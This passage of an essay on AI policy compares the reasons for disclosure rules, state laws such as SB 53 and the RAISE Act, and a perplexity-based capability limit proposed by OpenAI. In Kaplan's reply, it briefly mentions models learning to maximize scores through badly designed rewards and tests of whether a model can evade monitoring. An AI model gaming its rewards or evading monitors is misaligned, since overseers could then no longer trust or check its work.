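The eleventh point is a better example of what Sunstein describes. The two camps still disagree about whether AI that improves itself would cause an explosion of ability. But both want companies to report what their latest systems can do, because nobody can oversee work done in secret. This modest reason holds whoever is right about the explosion.

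The failure to find near-term disagreements is good evidence that the two camps can assess many of the same questions by the same standards. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond if events supported one side's view, because their predictions for the next few years hardly differed. Only a few people took part, and they wanted to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich that this willingness is itself valuable. Learning to argue in another group's terms takes effort, so people who do it show that they mean to cooperate.

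However, the two camps may have agreed on a wrong prediction. Under the fourth point, both predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after they made this prediction, AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so both camps were wrong if mathematics counts as science.

### Why a cheap rule can win over both sides

Kapoor and Narayanan think common ground on policy matters more than common beliefs. Simple arithmetic shows how people can have the first without the second. Suppose that a rule would remove one hundredth of the risk of human extinction, and that the concerned put that risk at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, the medians from the 2023 study. With 8 billion people alive, the rule saves, on average:

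- for the concerned, 8 billion × 0.20 × 0.01 = 16 million lives;
- for the skeptics, 8 billion × 0.0012 × 0.01 = 96,000 lives.

The first figure is 167 times the second, but 96,000 lives is still a large number. Both groups should support the rule if it does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, but only the concerned should support it if it does as much harm as a million deaths.

Disclosure is cheap by this measure. If all the reports and audits cost $1 billion, and we value a life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do, the cost is equivalent to 100 lives. A skeptic should then accept the rule even if it removes only about 1/100,000 of the risk.

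This calculation assumes that expected lives are an acceptable measure, so that a 1% chance of saving 100 people is worth as much as saving one person for certain. It counts only people alive now and does not subtract the many who will die of other causes before 2100. It treats the study's figures as estimates of extinction, although the forecasters also counted other irreversible disasters. It also assumes that both groups think the rule would work equally well. Someone who thinks the state has no right to inspect a private laboratory could reject the whole calculation.

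It also gives Andreessen no reason to support the rule, because one hundredth of a zero risk is zero. He would need a different reason, such as learning about security flaws before criminals exploit them. Disclosure rules have several such benefits, which helps them win support from people who don't believe in the catastrophe.

### What the states agreed on

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a less burdensome bill also by Wiener. It mostly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious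 incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 singles out the largest models too, so that can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. A better explanation is that if the state draws the line in the wrong place, a law that requires a report does much less damage than one that can block a product. After the veto, Newsom also asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

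Two companies became more favorable to state laws as well. Anthropic had said that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it wasn't certain. It endorsed SB 53, arguing that the law would formalize what leading developers already did and that AI would keep advancing whether or not the federal government acted. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. It still preferred a national law in December 2025, but it welcomed New York's RAISE Act because it saw similar rules in two large states as a step toward a single standard.

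The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul made the act less demanding by negotiating the removal of that ban. The final act is close to SB 53, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than SB 53's 15 days. By contrast, Illinois tightened its rules in July 2026 with what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required annual audits.

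These laws are weaker evidence of shared reasons than the joint statement is. OpenAI argued for the RAISE Act on the grounds of uniform rules, which someone who thought AI was harmless could also have done. Meanwhile, Brockman was funding the campaign to replace state laws with one national approach. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode the states, OpenAI might well prefer it, in which case its support for New York's law was a strategic bargain. thezvi notes that Amodei says he opposes broad federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. Such a law would be a good version of Rawls's test because it would show which companies wanted the rules for their own sake.

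### A shared aim and a disputed measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently agreed on an aim but disagreed about how to measure it. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the industry set limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. They would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI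 calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier. He knew this would show competitors where OpenAI stood but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he publishes Anthropic's figures in return. His main objection is that OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and this can make it far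 more capable without changing the measure. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with an index of general ability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

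A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. If they designed the rewards badly, models might learn to maximize their scores instead of doing what people want.

People concerned about AI risk have similar doubts. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on perplexity would be good but other ways of slowing AI development would be better. They point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit.

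Pachocki had already conceded that his measure misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. So the two companies largely accept the same facts, and both think a good measure should track what models can do. Because they share that standard, evidence like Kaplan's table could settle their argument. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

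Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree about an abstraction can often agree on something more particular. That doesn't help here, because the companies agree on the abstraction and disagree about the particulars. Sunstein's 1994 lectures describe the same pattern among legislators, who often agree that a regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to decide what that means. "Sufficient safeguards" is similarly vague, and OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits. Rawls thought that an agreement on principles of justice was worthless unless people also agreed on how to assess the evidence for applying them, and the same is true of an agreement to stop at a limit that nobody can measure.

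Existing laws also have this problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model, so most of these models fall below it. His figure also makes Sacks's complaint about a cutoff of 10²⁵ less convincing, because that cutoff is more than a tenth of the compute used to train most of these models, not a hundredth.

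### Why agreement thins out at a pause

Pausing AI development would do far more harm than requiring a report. On the earlier invented assumption that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. The concerned put the risk of extinction at 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a one-year pause is worthwhile for them if it removes about 0.4% of the risk. The skeptics put the risk at 0.12%, or 9.6 million expected deaths, so for them the pause has to remove 63% of it. A ten-year pause would lead to 60 million more deaths. The concerned should accept it if it removes about 4% of the risk, while the skeptics should reject it even if it removes all of the risk. A skeptic can therefore consistently accept a law on audits and refuse a pause.

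Some people worried about AI risk have the opposite complaint, that the undemanding rules achieve too little. Thezvi considers even the practices that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks that may still support audits, but will worry that politicians will feel they have dealt with the problem once they have passed a law on audits.

A pause also takes away the losers' chance to try again, which is what Sunstein likes about modest agreements. Having to publish a report does a company little harm, but having to stop may put it out of business, and if the concerned are right, failing to stop could kill everyone. Sunstein grants that some of the largest changes in American law, including those that followed the Civil War and the New Deal, drew on ambitious theories of justice. A long pause might need that kind of argument too.

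People can still support a pause for different reasons. The Americans on the right and left who favored one in September's Politico poll probably had different dangers in mind. Such a coalition might be large enough to start a pause, but it would then have to decide when to end it. New safety rules might satisfy Sanders long before Lifland thought the risk was small enough, and even safe models might eliminate the jobs that Bannon wants to protect. Congress would have to decide which of these dangers had passed before lifting a pause, whereas a law on audits can stay in force without agreement on its main purpose.
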